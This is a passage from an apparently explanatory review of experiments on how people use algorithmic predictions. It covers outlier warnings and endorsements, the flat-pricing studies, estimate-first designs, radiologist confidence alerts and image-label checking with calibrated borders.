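On these figures, the two signals together removed roughly four fifths of the excess deviation, which is a better result than readers might infer from the 49% reduction in total deviation. The total also includes the deviation from the optimum that occurs even when people see only one kind of case, which nobody would expect a label to remove.

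The estimate is rough because it combines results from two experiments with different participants. It is also sensitive to the starting point. If people without signals in the second experiment had deviated only twice as much as people with one kind of case, both signals together would have reduced that ratio to 1.02, eliminating almost all of the excess.

If some excess did remain, there are several plausible reasons. People may sometimes overlook a signal. They still get less practice with each kind of case, and they may let one adjustment influence the other. For example, a person who has just subtracted 10 from four forecasts in a row may hesitate to subtract 50 from the fifth, even with a warning on the screen.

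### Cases just outside the training data

A signal that is either on or off suits cases that fall into two clearly separate kinds, but it suits fringeliers less well. Suppose an algorithm learned to forecast ice cream sales from days with temperatures between 10°C and 30°C. A day at 42°C is an obvious outlier, while a day at 31°C, just outside that range, is a fringelier. The forecast for 31°C is probably about as good as the one for 30°C, but a rule that warns whenever a feature leaves the training range would treat 31°C and 42°C alike.

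This could make a correct warning harmful. If the sales algorithm in the earlier example predicts 15 units too high on a fringelier, a person without signals, who subtracts 20 from every prediction, ends up 5 units too low. A person with both signals, who subtracts 34 from any prediction with a warning, ends up 19 units too low. The warning is correct, since the feature is outside the range, but it makes the final prediction 14 units worse.

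The signals save that person 6.8 units per case on the ordinary mix of inliers and outliers. They would stop being worthwhile on average if fringeliers made up more than about a third of all cases:

6.8 × (1 − *f*) = 14 × *f*, so *f* ≈ 0.33

If the algorithm's error instead rises steeply at the edge of its data, so that its prediction is already 40 units too high for a fringelier, the warning helps there too. The person who subtracts 34 is then 6 units from the optimum, and the person who subtracts 20 is 20 units away.

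In their third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues included fringeliers, which are cases near the boundary between ordinary cases and outliers, and found that warnings and endorsements remained useful. This is reassuring because real data contain many such cases, and a remedy that worked only for extreme outliers would have few uses. People may still have overcorrected some individual fringeliers, as long as they gained more elsewhere. The result also doesn't apply to incorrect signals, because the label on a fringelier can be true even when a person draws too strong a conclusion from it.

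Fringeliers are unusual because a feature's value is slightly too high or too low. Other cases are unusual because of how their features combine. A system that checked features one at a time could endorse the prediction for the flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which would give the person a reason to accept a price that is far too high.

### From an online experiment to a workplace

The experimenters knew the optimal prediction for each case, so they could measure deviation from it directly. At work, people see only what actually happened, and that depends partly on chance. The two are related by

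Average squared error = (deviation from the optimal prediction)² + variance due to chance

Suppose a manager's forecasts are each 14 units away from the best possible prediction, and sales vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 30. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is about 33.1. Cutting the 14-unit gap by 49% reduces the typical error to 30.8, or by only 7%. If the standard deviation were 5, the same cut would reduce the typical error by 41%. A firm that tried the signals in a noisy market might therefore see little change in its error figures, even if the signals worked as well as they did in the experiment. It would also need many cases to detect the change.

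The experiments also asked for numerical predictions, where every small improvement counts, but many decisions depend on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. If a lender accepts every applicant with a predicted default risk below 10%, a warning that moves a person's estimate from 9% to 11% changes the decision, but one that moves it from 4% to 7% does not. A 49% reduction in deviation could therefore improve many decisions or hardly any, depending on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

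Professionals probably differ from online participants in ways that could make signals either less or more useful to them. They may already recognise many outliers, as the child-welfare workers seemed to recognise some bad scores, so a signal would add less. But they may also be better at choosing the right correction after a warning. Experiments are also short, so they can't show whether people still pay attention to a warning after seeing it every working day for a year.

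The signals in these experiments were correct by design, so participants were right to trust them. People may also trust faulty signals. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025, *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*) found that participants relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were mistaken.

Endorsements may have another drawback that a simple prediction task would not reveal. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and an endorsement could have a similar effect. Less effort does no harm in the sales example, where every inlier needs the same correction of 10 units, but it would if some inliers had problems of their own that only a careful reader would find, such as a leaking roof in a flat of ordinary size.

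Related work addresses different questions. The remedies in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* dealt with facts that the algorithm lacked, so comparing their effects with the 49% here would not show which approach is stronger. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested general notices about AI mistakes, which leave people to find the bad cases themselves. *Accuracy Obsession*, also by DiSorbo and Ferreira, is about people who value an AI's accuracy above their own pay even when the accuracy is irrelevant. That tendency could matter for warnings at work, where the most accurate prediction and the most profitable decision sometimes differ.

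## Does a warning work by making people notice what is unusual?

A warning may help because it points out something the person had missed, or because it makes them trust the prediction less. The experiments in the previous section can't separate these two effects because they measured only how close people came to the right answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence from four experiments in which they asked 3,800 people to price flats with the help of a model. The results suggest that people accept some bad predictions because they overlook unusual details, but this is probably not the only reason.

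### Seeing the formula made corrections smaller

The researchers tested whether people do better with a model whose workings they can see. In the first experiment, 1,250 people on Mechanical Turk priced flats on the Upper West Side. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw a black box that gave the same prices without showing how. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but everyone could see all eight features of each flat. One group had no model.

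Participants practised on ten flats and learned the sale price after each one. They then priced twelve new flats without feedback. For each new flat, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The researchers put the two one-bedroom flats with too many bathrooms last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The real flat had two bathrooms and the invented 726-square-foot one had three.

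For the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its displayed price of $1.5 million than people with a black-box model did (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected a visible formula to help people catch the mistakes. Those who saw the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, so as a group they barely corrected the model's price.

The second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The result was the same among 750 new participants. The model's price for the three-bathroom flat was $150,000, and people who saw the two-feature formula gave an average price of $146,000.

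For the flat with two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in either experiment, but it made their estimates less accurate in both. This is possible because the distance from the model's price ignores direction. A person who added $100,000 to the model's price moved as far as one who subtracted $100,000, but only the second got closer to the sale price.

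People with a model priced this flat more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people without one. On ordinary flats, people with a model did better than people without one, but would have done better still by accepting its predictions. They changed good predictions too much and bad ones too little, which fits naïve adjusting.

### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve flats before they heard about any model. They then went through the flats again, saw their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final estimate. This order allowed the researchers to calculate the weight each person gave the model, known as the *weight of advice*:

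Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a predicted price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight ranged from 0.55 for people with the two-feature black box to 0.64 for people who could see either formula.

In the third experiment, seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference to how much people corrected the price of either odd flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. But this experiment had three practice flats instead of ten, nobody guessed the model's predictions, and people had their own first estimate in front of them. Any of these changes might explain why the difference was no longer significant.

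A pilot study also revealed a problem with asking people to estimate first. For each flat, people gave an estimate, saw the model's price and then revised their estimate. Over successive flats, those who could see the two-feature formula began to give first estimates closer to the model's prices, which they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned to apply the formula themselves. Someone who works with a model for months could do the same, and their own estimate would then repeat the model's mistake about bathrooms.

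### A red message about bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the coefficients had too much to look at and missed the odd layouts. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 new participants, using only the two-feature model. Each participant saw either the formula or a black box, and either got a message about the odd flats or didn't, which made four groups of about 200.

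The message appeared in red above the flat: "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms". Below the flat, people saw a second line with a request to "take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration".

After five practice flats and five ordinary test flats, everyone priced two invented flats with one bedroom and three bathrooms. An ordinary flat with one bathroom came between them. The formula gives these prices for the odd flats:

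| Size | Three bathrooms at $350,000 | Floor area at $1,000 per square foot | Fixed deduction | Model's price | Price with one bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1,050,000 | $726,000 | −$260,000 | $1,516,000 | $816,000 |
| 350 square feet | $1,050,000 | $350,000 | −$260,000 | $1,140,000 | $440,000 |

The $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms is 46% of the larger flat's price and 61% of the smaller one's. The smaller flat comes to about $3,260 per square foot, nearly three times the figure for the ordinary flat shown between them.

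People no longer guessed what the model would predict. For each flat, they saw the model's price, rated their confidence in it and then gave their own estimate. The researchers subtracted the model's price from each estimate and kept the sign of the difference to tell whether people had moved in the right direction.

The message pushed people's estimates further below the model's price for both flats (p < 0.001). Average estimates were highest, and closest to the model's price, among people who saw the formula and got no message. People who saw a black-box model and got no message came next, and the two groups that got a message gave the lowest estimates.

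The test statistics imply that the message lowered estimates by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person shown the message would give a lower price than a random person not shown it about 60% of the time. This is a modest effect for a red notice about an error of probably hundreds of thousands of dollars.

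As before, among people without a message, those who saw the formula corrected less than those with a black box, on both flats (p < 0.001). Among people with a message, the difference was not significant for either flat. The evidence is stronger for the larger flat, where the gap shrank from about 0.37 standard deviations to almost zero (p = 0.996). For the smaller flat, it shrank from about 0.35 to 0.16 (p = 0.101), and a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The message may therefore have only partly offset the harm from showing the formula.

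### Overload, anchoring or obedience

All four experiments used the 726-square-foot flat, so its results can be compared:

| Experiment | Numbers in view when people gave their final estimate | Did people who saw the formula correct less? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Model's price and their guess at it | Yes |
| Second | Model's price and their guess at it | Yes |
| Third | Model's price and their own first estimate | No significant difference |
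| Fourth, without message | Model's price | Yes |
| Fourth, with message | Model's price | No significant difference |

The researchers' main explanation is *information overload*, meaning the screen held more than people could take in. A person reading coefficients may never compare the number of bedrooms with the number of bathrooms. The two-feature formula might have made that comparison especially unlikely, because it drew attention to bathrooms and floor area but left out bedrooms.

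The first two experiments offer some support for this. People who saw all eight coefficients had the most to read. Even on ordinary flats, they were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, moved furthest from its prices when they should have followed them, and gave the least accurate estimates. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the differences in accuracy were small. In the first experiment they were at most about $16,000, on flats that sold for an average of $1.2 million.

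Another possible explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number you have already seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses at the model's price stayed on the screen while they gave their final estimates. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed accurately, so for the odd flats they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box guessed lower, which may have pulled their final estimates down. The fourth experiment removed the guess, but among people who got no message, those who saw the formula still corrected less, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The model's own price was still in view, though, and could have anchored everyone.

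The low guesses also suggest that some people who were given a black-box model did notice the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these people wrongly assumed that the model would account for it. A message that only pointed out the bathrooms would not correct that belief.

The message seems to have helped people with a black-box model too, since their average estimates were lower with the message than without it. These people had no coefficients to distract them. Perhaps eight features were enough to keep them from noticing the odd layout, or perhaps the message did more than direct their attention.

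The warning gave participants an instruction, and they may have changed their estimates because the researchers seemed to want them to. But it didn't specify a direction, and the estimates fell on average. Obedience alone can't explain that, unless participants assumed that "unusual" means "worth less".

A further experiment could separate these effects by highlighting the two numbers for one group, giving another group only the instruction, and telling a third that the model was trained on few flats like this one. It could also use an eye tracker to check whether people who accept a price of $1.5 million ever looked at the number of bedrooms. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) used an eye tracker to trigger cues, which improved the performance of military mission commanders in a simulated command centre.

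### What two overpriced flats cannot show

The invented flats had no sale price, so the fourth experiment shows that people moved down but not how much more accurate they became. If *b* is what a flat is really worth and *m* is the model's price, then a lower estimate *u* is an improvement as long as

2*b* − *m* < *u* < *m*

If the larger flat is worth $900,000, any estimate between $284,000 and $1,516,000 is more accurate than the model's. If the smaller flat is worth $500,000, the lower end of that range falls below zero, so any estimate below the model's is more accurate. The message therefore almost certainly moved the average estimates in a useful direction, but some people may have lowered their estimates too much for the larger flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can check how low individual estimates went.

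Every message also marked a flat that the model had overpriced. A person who took 20% off whenever red text appeared would have looked just like one who understood the problem with the bathrooms. The model priced the ordinary flat between the two odd ones $292,000 too low. If a message had appeared there by mistake, a 20% cut would have left the estimate about $468,000 too low. The experiment included no false alarms, so it can't show how often people would have lowered their estimates in response to one.

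The fourth experiment also had no group that worked without a model. In the first two experiments, such people priced the two-bathroom flat more accurately than people who had seen a prediction. Without that comparison in the fourth, it is unclear whether the message brought people all the way back to the accuracy they would have reached alone or only part of the way.

The researchers also knew which features to name. They suggest training a second model to detect outliers, but it may flag a flat as unusual without identifying why. Even their own message mentioned only bedrooms and bathrooms, although the 350-square-foot flat was also much smaller than any other in the fourth experiment, where the next smallest was 532 square feet.

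### Highlighting what the model lacks

A later experiment on house prices tested a different attention cue. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues gave 664 people a model that lacked three of the eight features shown on the screen: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the material and finish. One group got no prompts. Another learned at the start which features the model lacked. A third group learned this too, and then saw those features highlighted in yellow for every house.

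This experiment avoided one weakness of the study on flats. Adding the missing features to the model would have raised its prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the other half, so people couldn't do well by always adjusting the prediction in the same direction.

The highlights changed how people worked. Participants with a lot of experience of browsing homes relied more on a combination of the model's price and the missing features, where similar people without highlights often gave the model less weight. Less experienced participants made more use of the material rating. But accuracy did not improve significantly:

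| Prompts | How much closer people came to the sale price than the model did, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and on every house | $20,226 |

The single prompt at the start made less experienced people less accurate. They knew the model was missing something but had no reminder of what it was.

The highlights may have added little because most people had already found the useful features. Participants in all groups learned to use the number of bathrooms and the material rating, and 80% mentioned at least one of the missing features when they described their method. They had only eight features to read, and they practised on twelve houses with feedback. The highlights also marked the same features on every house, so people couldn't use them to tell which predictions were worst.

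Questions may direct attention better than highlights do. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), AI-generated questions about a suggestion made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence had no significant effect.

### Asking for the person's estimate first

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommend asking people for a prediction before showing them the model's, so that they look at each case carefully. Other studies have tested this more directly. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness testimony. A fictitious AI assessed the defendant's guilt correctly in the first two cases, but in the last it contradicted the testimony. People who gave their own judgement first were more accurate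 when the AI was wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) also found that people over-relied on an AI less when they were made to think before accepting its answer than when they were given explanations. In one of the methods it tested, people had to decide which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate before they saw the AI's answer. The methods mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

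But people who decide first may also resist good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers straight away, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, their accuracy was:

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
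| AI's answers shown straight away | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

At face value, deciding first costs two percentage points when the AI is right and gains four when it is wrong. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the two effects balance when

4 × *e* = 2 × (1 − *e*), so *e* = 1/3

The AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings, so deciding first would have lowered accuracy overall. Nineteen people are too few to measure such small differences well, but the calculation shows why asking for an estimate first suits some cases better than others. It could improve accuracy on outliers, where an algorithm may well be wrong more than a third of the time, and slightly reduce it on inliers. A system that can detect outliers could ask for a first estimate only in those cases.

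Radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis revised only 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI. People may be more willing to change an answer they are unsure of. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. The analysis covered only 206 answers from 27 people, but the result suggests a problem with outliers, because somebody who has no idea what a tiny flat with three bathrooms is worth will have little confidence in their first estimate and may replace it with a much worse one from the algorithm.

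Many people settle on a figure between their own estimate and the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in computational pathology had an average weight of advice of 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. If a person first values the larger odd flat at $800,000 and then moves halfway to the model's price, they end up at $1,158,000. Their first estimate has helped, but the final one is still $358,000 higher.

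People may also dislike having to wait for the AI's answer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. The AI improved their counts about four times as much when they used it as a later quality check as when they had it from the start. Many still preferred to have it from the start because they felt it made them faster and more confident.

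*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by having the person and the AI decide separately, with a tiebreaker to settle any disagreement. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this worked better than giving people the AI's advice. One reason is that the tiebreaker often sided with the AI when the AI was right, whereas people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it too rarely. It can also catch an outlier that the person has not noticed. Someone who overlooks the extra bathrooms might price the larger flat as an ordinary one-bedroom, at about $800,000, and the gap between that figure and the AI's $1,516,000 would send the case to the tiebreaker.

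## Do the signals help doctors and people who check image labels?

Warnings and endorsements made people's numerical predictions more accurate in online experiments, but the evidence from doctors and people who check image labels is mixed. People with only seconds to find a model's mistakes do better when its confidence is lower on the pictures it gets wrong. Radiologists were not significantly more accurate with alerts about very high and very low confidence. Several clinical studies found that doctors trusted an AI more or worked faster when they could see its uncertainty, but that doesn't necessarily mean they got more cases right.

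### Which alerts doctors wanted

Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, first interviewed four radiologists and four other physicians while they checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. The researchers used slides that imitated a diagnostic aid. Each slide showed an X-ray, the AI's answer and its confidence, on a scale from 50% (completely unsure) to 100%. If the answer was pneumonia, a heat map marked the parts of the image that had influenced it most. Some slides also had one of four alerts:

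| Alert | What it marked | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Confidence of 97% to 99% | All but one of the eight |
| Low confidence | Confidence of 53% to 55% | All four non-radiologists; radiologists were divided |
| Unusual input | An X-ray that looked like a child's | All four non-radiologists and one radiologist |
| Unusual explanation | A heat map focused outside the lungs | Three non-radiologists; the least popular alert overall |

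The high-confidence alert is an endorsement, and the other three are warnings. Doctors mostly valued the endorsement when they disagreed with the AI. Four found it a useful reason to reconsider their first answer. One would have wanted a third opinion in that situation, and another would have looked for earlier images and more of the patient's history. A couple of participants worried that the alert would push them towards the AI's answer. One thought this might be acceptable when the answer was pneumonia, because it is better to suspect pneumonia too often than to miss it.

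Radiologists who found the low-confidence alert useful took it as permission to ignore the AI and rely on their own skills. Radensky and colleagues suggest that the other physicians liked the warnings more than radiologists did because they depend more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable.

Participants disagreed about the alert for unusual input. Four disregarded the AI's answer when they saw it, and one found the alert useful as a sign that the model's training data included few children. Another called an AI that makes excuses for itself "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to read the alert several times to understand it. A different participant thought the confidence figure already gave them everything they needed. But a neural network can report very high confidence for an input far from its training data, and the alert is most useful in those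 cases.

Participants often noticed a misplaced heat map without the alert. Its wording also misled one of them, who thought it meant the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion" about an exceptional case. Another trusted the AI more after the alert, because the system had at least detected that its heat map was in the wrong place.

The eight people interviewed saw far more unusual X-rays than they would in a hospital, so their opinions can't show whether the alerts would cause alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to frequent alerts.

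### What happened to radiologists' accuracy

Radensky and colleagues then tested the two confidence alerts on 33 other radiologists. They left out the alerts for unusual input and unusual explanations, which the radiologists in the interviews had liked less and which seemed to need much more design work. So they did not test whether a warning about an unusual X-ray makes doctors more accurate, although that warning is the closest of the four alerts to the outlier warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements*.

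After three practice X-rays, each radiologist assessed nine with alerts and nine without. Before seeing the AI's answer, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the X-ray showed signs suspicious for pneumonia. They then saw the answer and rated the X-ray again. The researchers measured how much closer the second rating was to the correct end of the scale, so moving from 2 to 3 for a patient with pneumonia counted as one point closer.

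Each set of nine included two X-rays on which the AI's confidence was high (96% and 99%) and two on which it was low (51% and 56%). In each pair, the AI was right about one X-ray and wrong about the other. The researchers compared ratings with and without the alert for each of the four combinations of confidence and correctness and found no significant differences.

The statistical test ignores anyone who moved their answer equally far with and without the alert. The results imply that, for each combination, probably fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists moved their answers by different amounts. So the alerts seem to have rarely changed anyone's answer, rather than helping some radiologists and misleading about as many others.

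The radiologists didn't show a clear preference for the alerts either. Asked whether they would use each version of the assistant, they gave the one with alerts a median of 4 out of 7 and the one without a median of 3. The difference was not significant. These ratings didn't reflect the enthusiasm for high-confidence alerts in the interviews, but the question combined both kinds of alert, and radiologists may still want one of them.

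*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) also found that doctors can want a feature that doesn't protect them from errors. In a survey of 33 physicians, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But when the researchers showed them false diagnoses with explanations, half of the participants trusted the diagnoses.

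### Why the confidence alerts may have changed so little

The radiologists could already see the confidence figure, so an alert beside "99%" adds little information. Radensky and colleagues suggest that alerts might help more with a model whose confidence varies less obviously. If a model rarely goes above 70%, for example, a confidence of 78% is unusually high, but a doctor who doesn't know the model's usual range would not realise this. An alert for unusual input could also add information, since the confidence figure may not show that the patient is a child.

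There were also few mistakes to correct. On average, the radiologists' first answers were right for seven of the eight X-rays with very high or low confidence. Each person saw four of these with an alert, which makes 132 judgements in all:

33 × 4 × 1/8 ≈ 17 wrong first answers

If the alerts had led radiologists to correct a third of these errors, only five or six answers would have changed, spread over four comparisons. The alerts could also have helped radiologists whose first answer was right, by moving them closer to the end of the scale or by keeping the AI from misleading them. But the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest benefit.

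The X-rays were easy partly because the researchers wanted to be sure of the correct answers. They started with 92 candidates and kept only those on which five expert radiologists agreed. This made the labels reliable but removed the difficult cases where doctors are most likely to need help. They ended up with 35 examples, six of which they made by switching the AI's answer on an X-ray they already had.

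The alerts were also shorter and less noticeable than those in the interviews, and 33 people is a small sample when each person sees only one X-ray of each kind with an alert.

Another limitation is that the AI was right on half of the X-rays with a high-confidence alert and half of those with a low-confidence alert, so the alerts carried no information about which answers to trust. A radiologist who moved towards every endorsed answer would have gained accuracy on one X-ray and lost it on the other. This design can show whether alerts influence people, but not how much accuracy they would add in a hospital where high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones.

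The result is good evidence that repeating a visible number does little for specialists on easy X-rays, but weak evidence about harder cases, doctors who depend more on the AI, and warnings that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

### Abnormal cases and information about the model

Researchers can more easily recruit large samples for tasks that need no medical training. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations came from real models, and the researchers chose the questions so that half were wrong.

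Half of the wrong recommendations came with something abnormal. For the animals, the model gave both possible answers very low and nearly equal probabilities. For the crowds, at least one photograph was dark, blurry or otherwise flawed. The other half came with nothing suspicious.

Participants answered some questions without a recommendation and others with one. For some of the questions with a recommendation, they could choose to watch four short videos, and for others they had to watch them. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar questions and its output for that question.

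| Situation | Correct answers, animals | Correct answers, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct recommendation | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendation, nothing abnormal | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong recommendation, something abnormal | 28.4% | 40.6% |

People rejected wrong advice significantly more often in abnormal cases. But they still followed it 72% of the time for animals and 59% for crowds, and they did far worse than people who had no advice. Some of the difference between abnormal and normal cases may come from the pictures, since some pairs of crowds can be easier to compare than others.

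The videos did not improve accuracy. People who had to watch them agreed with the model more often than people who saw only its recommendation. The increase was 8 percentage points for crowds, which was significant, and 3.7 points for animals, which was not. When a recommendation was wrong but had nothing abnormal about it, people who watched any of the four videos followed it significantly more often. The trend was in the same direction in abnormal cases but was not significant.

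Suresh and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less in abnormal cases than in normal ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was right. Information about the model still failed to raise accuracy, but the two findings are consistent because the second comes from comparing people who had the information with people who did not. A dark photograph may have made people more careful, but there is no sign that a video about the training data added to this.

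The training-data video was also the same for every question in a task. It described what the model had learned from, but people had to work out for themselves whether the picture in front of them was different. The video about the model's output was closer to a warning because it showed the probabilities for each question. Its effect seemed to depend on how well people had done on a test of maths and logic. With animals, high scorers rejected abnormal recommendations more often after watching it, while low scorers rejected them less often. Most of these differences were not significant, but they suggest that two low, nearly equal probabilities work as a warning only for people who know what those probabilities mean.

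### Finding mistakes among fifteen pictures

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their collaborators studied a simpler signal, a coloured border around each image. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) had 130 people check image labels from one of two models. The uncalibrated model was highly confident both when it was right and when it was wrong. The calibrated model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and people who worked with it did better.

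Meyers, Murry and colleagues describe the task in more detail in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* and analyse what the participants wrote about it. In each of ten rounds, people had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures of cats and dogs, about three of which had the wrong label. The border around a picture was green if the model's confidence was at least 80% and yellow if it was lower. People started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

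Green borders therefore served as endorsements and yellow ones as warnings. With the calibrated model, the borders showed people where to look, which helps when they have only a second for each picture. If yellow borders mark just the three mistakes, a person who trusts them can spend five seconds on each. Once someone looks at a mislabelled picture, the correction is usually obvious, since most adults can tell a cat from a dog. The radiologists, by contrast, saw one X-ray at a time, so an alert could not save them any searching. Even when they knew that the AI might be wrong, they still had to work out what the X-ray showed.

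The participants' comments support this explanation. People with the calibrated model mentioned the borders more often when they described their strategy, and people with the uncalibrated model more often described checking every picture. One person with the calibrated model kept losing money until they decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border".

Engineers design calibrated models partly to deal with unfamiliar images. During training, they show the model pictures from outside its categories so that it learns to be less confident about them. But this experiment used only pictures of cats and dogs, the models' two categories, so it didn't test warnings about outliers. It is still good evidence that people can use well-placed warnings to find ordinary mistakes.

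*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, did include unfamiliar animals. In the study, 130 people completed five 18-second trials. Each trial showed 15 pictures, five of them mislabelled. The mistakes were all on cats and dogs for one group, and all on small mammals such as squirrels, mislabelled as cats or dogs, for the other. Participants knew that the model couldn't classify other animals, and they could correct a label to "cat", "dog" or "other". Every mistake had a yellow border in both groups.

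The researchers expected people to correct the unfamiliar animals faster and more accurately, because the reason for each warning would be clear. The results were:

| Measure | Mistakes on cats and dogs | Mistakes on unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of five | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Average time to correct a mistake | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| How well people felt they understood the model, out of five | 2.85 | 3.18 |

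People who saw unfamiliar animals corrected mistakes a little sooner and felt they understood the model better, but they missed more mistakes (0.75 per trial, compared with 0.43 in the other group). The groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to rely on the model.

Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent because the model flagged every unfamiliar animal. They would then have scanned the pictures less carefully, while the other group slowed down to work out what was wrong with each cat or dog. But the researchers warn that the difference in corrections is small and may be due to chance.

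The difference in speed may not be a sign of carelessness at all. An average of more than nine seconds in an 18-second trial suggests that the clock ran from the start of the trial. If people make corrections at a steady pace, those who make more of them will finish later, which raises their average time. The average time for *k* evenly spaced corrections is proportional to *k* + 1, so the expected ratio between the groups is

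(4.57 + 1) ÷ (4.25 + 1) ≈ 1.06

The group that corrected more mistakes took 6% longer on average. Both groups may therefore have worked at the same pace, and the group that corrected fewer may have stopped slightly earlier or overlooked more pictures.

The experiment also had no group without warnings, so it doesn't show that warnings about unfamiliar animals did any harm. It shows that people can miss mistakes even when yellow borders mark every mistake and nothing else. Some participants ignored the borders and checked everything. One noticed that only the yellow pictures were wrong but still didn't trust the model and checked all fifteen, and an endorsement can't save time for someone who does that.

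In another experiment from the same research programme, reported in *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant worked with models that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, people trusted the inaccurate but confident model less, did worse with it and took longer to decide. They seem to have realised that the model was unreliable, but without borders to guide them, they still had to find its mistakes themselves.

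### Higher trust and faster reviews

Clinical studies often measure trust and time, which are easier to assess than the quality of a diagnosis. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that outlines infected areas on spine scans. They estimated its uncertainty by running it many times with random parts of the network switched off. They then made a map highlighting areas where the runs gave unclear or conflicting results.

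Nine physicians reviewed 30 scans with the model's outlines. Half of the scans also had the uncertainty map.

| Measure | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's outline, out of five | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rating of the outline's quality, out of five | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences were significant. But the physicians did not correct the outlines or make a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the map made them more accurate.

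Higher average trust is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers had chosen ten scans with good outlines, ten with mediocre ones and ten with poor ones. A map that helped physicians judge the outlines should have raised their trust in the good ones and lowered it in the poor ones. The average could have risen because physicians trusted the good outlines more, or because a colourful map made every outline look more credible. The saving of 6.6 seconds could likewise mean that physicians went straight to the doubtful areas, or that they stopped checking the rest.

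The difference matters most when the model fails. The set included five obvious failures, and the map highlighted the wrong areas in four of them. In the fifth it did not, so a physician who had learned to rely on the map would have had less reason to look for the error. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

The map raised trust by 0.9 points among residents, the least experienced physicians, by 0.7 among attending physicians, and by 0.4 among the most senior group. Each level had only three people, so the pattern may reflect individual differences, but it fits the interviews in which non-radiologists wanted alerts more than radiologists did.

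In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists who saw a plot of the AI's uncertainty also trusted it significantly more by the end of the experiment than those who didn't. Their average trust over the whole experiment was 77 out of 100, compared with 70 for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

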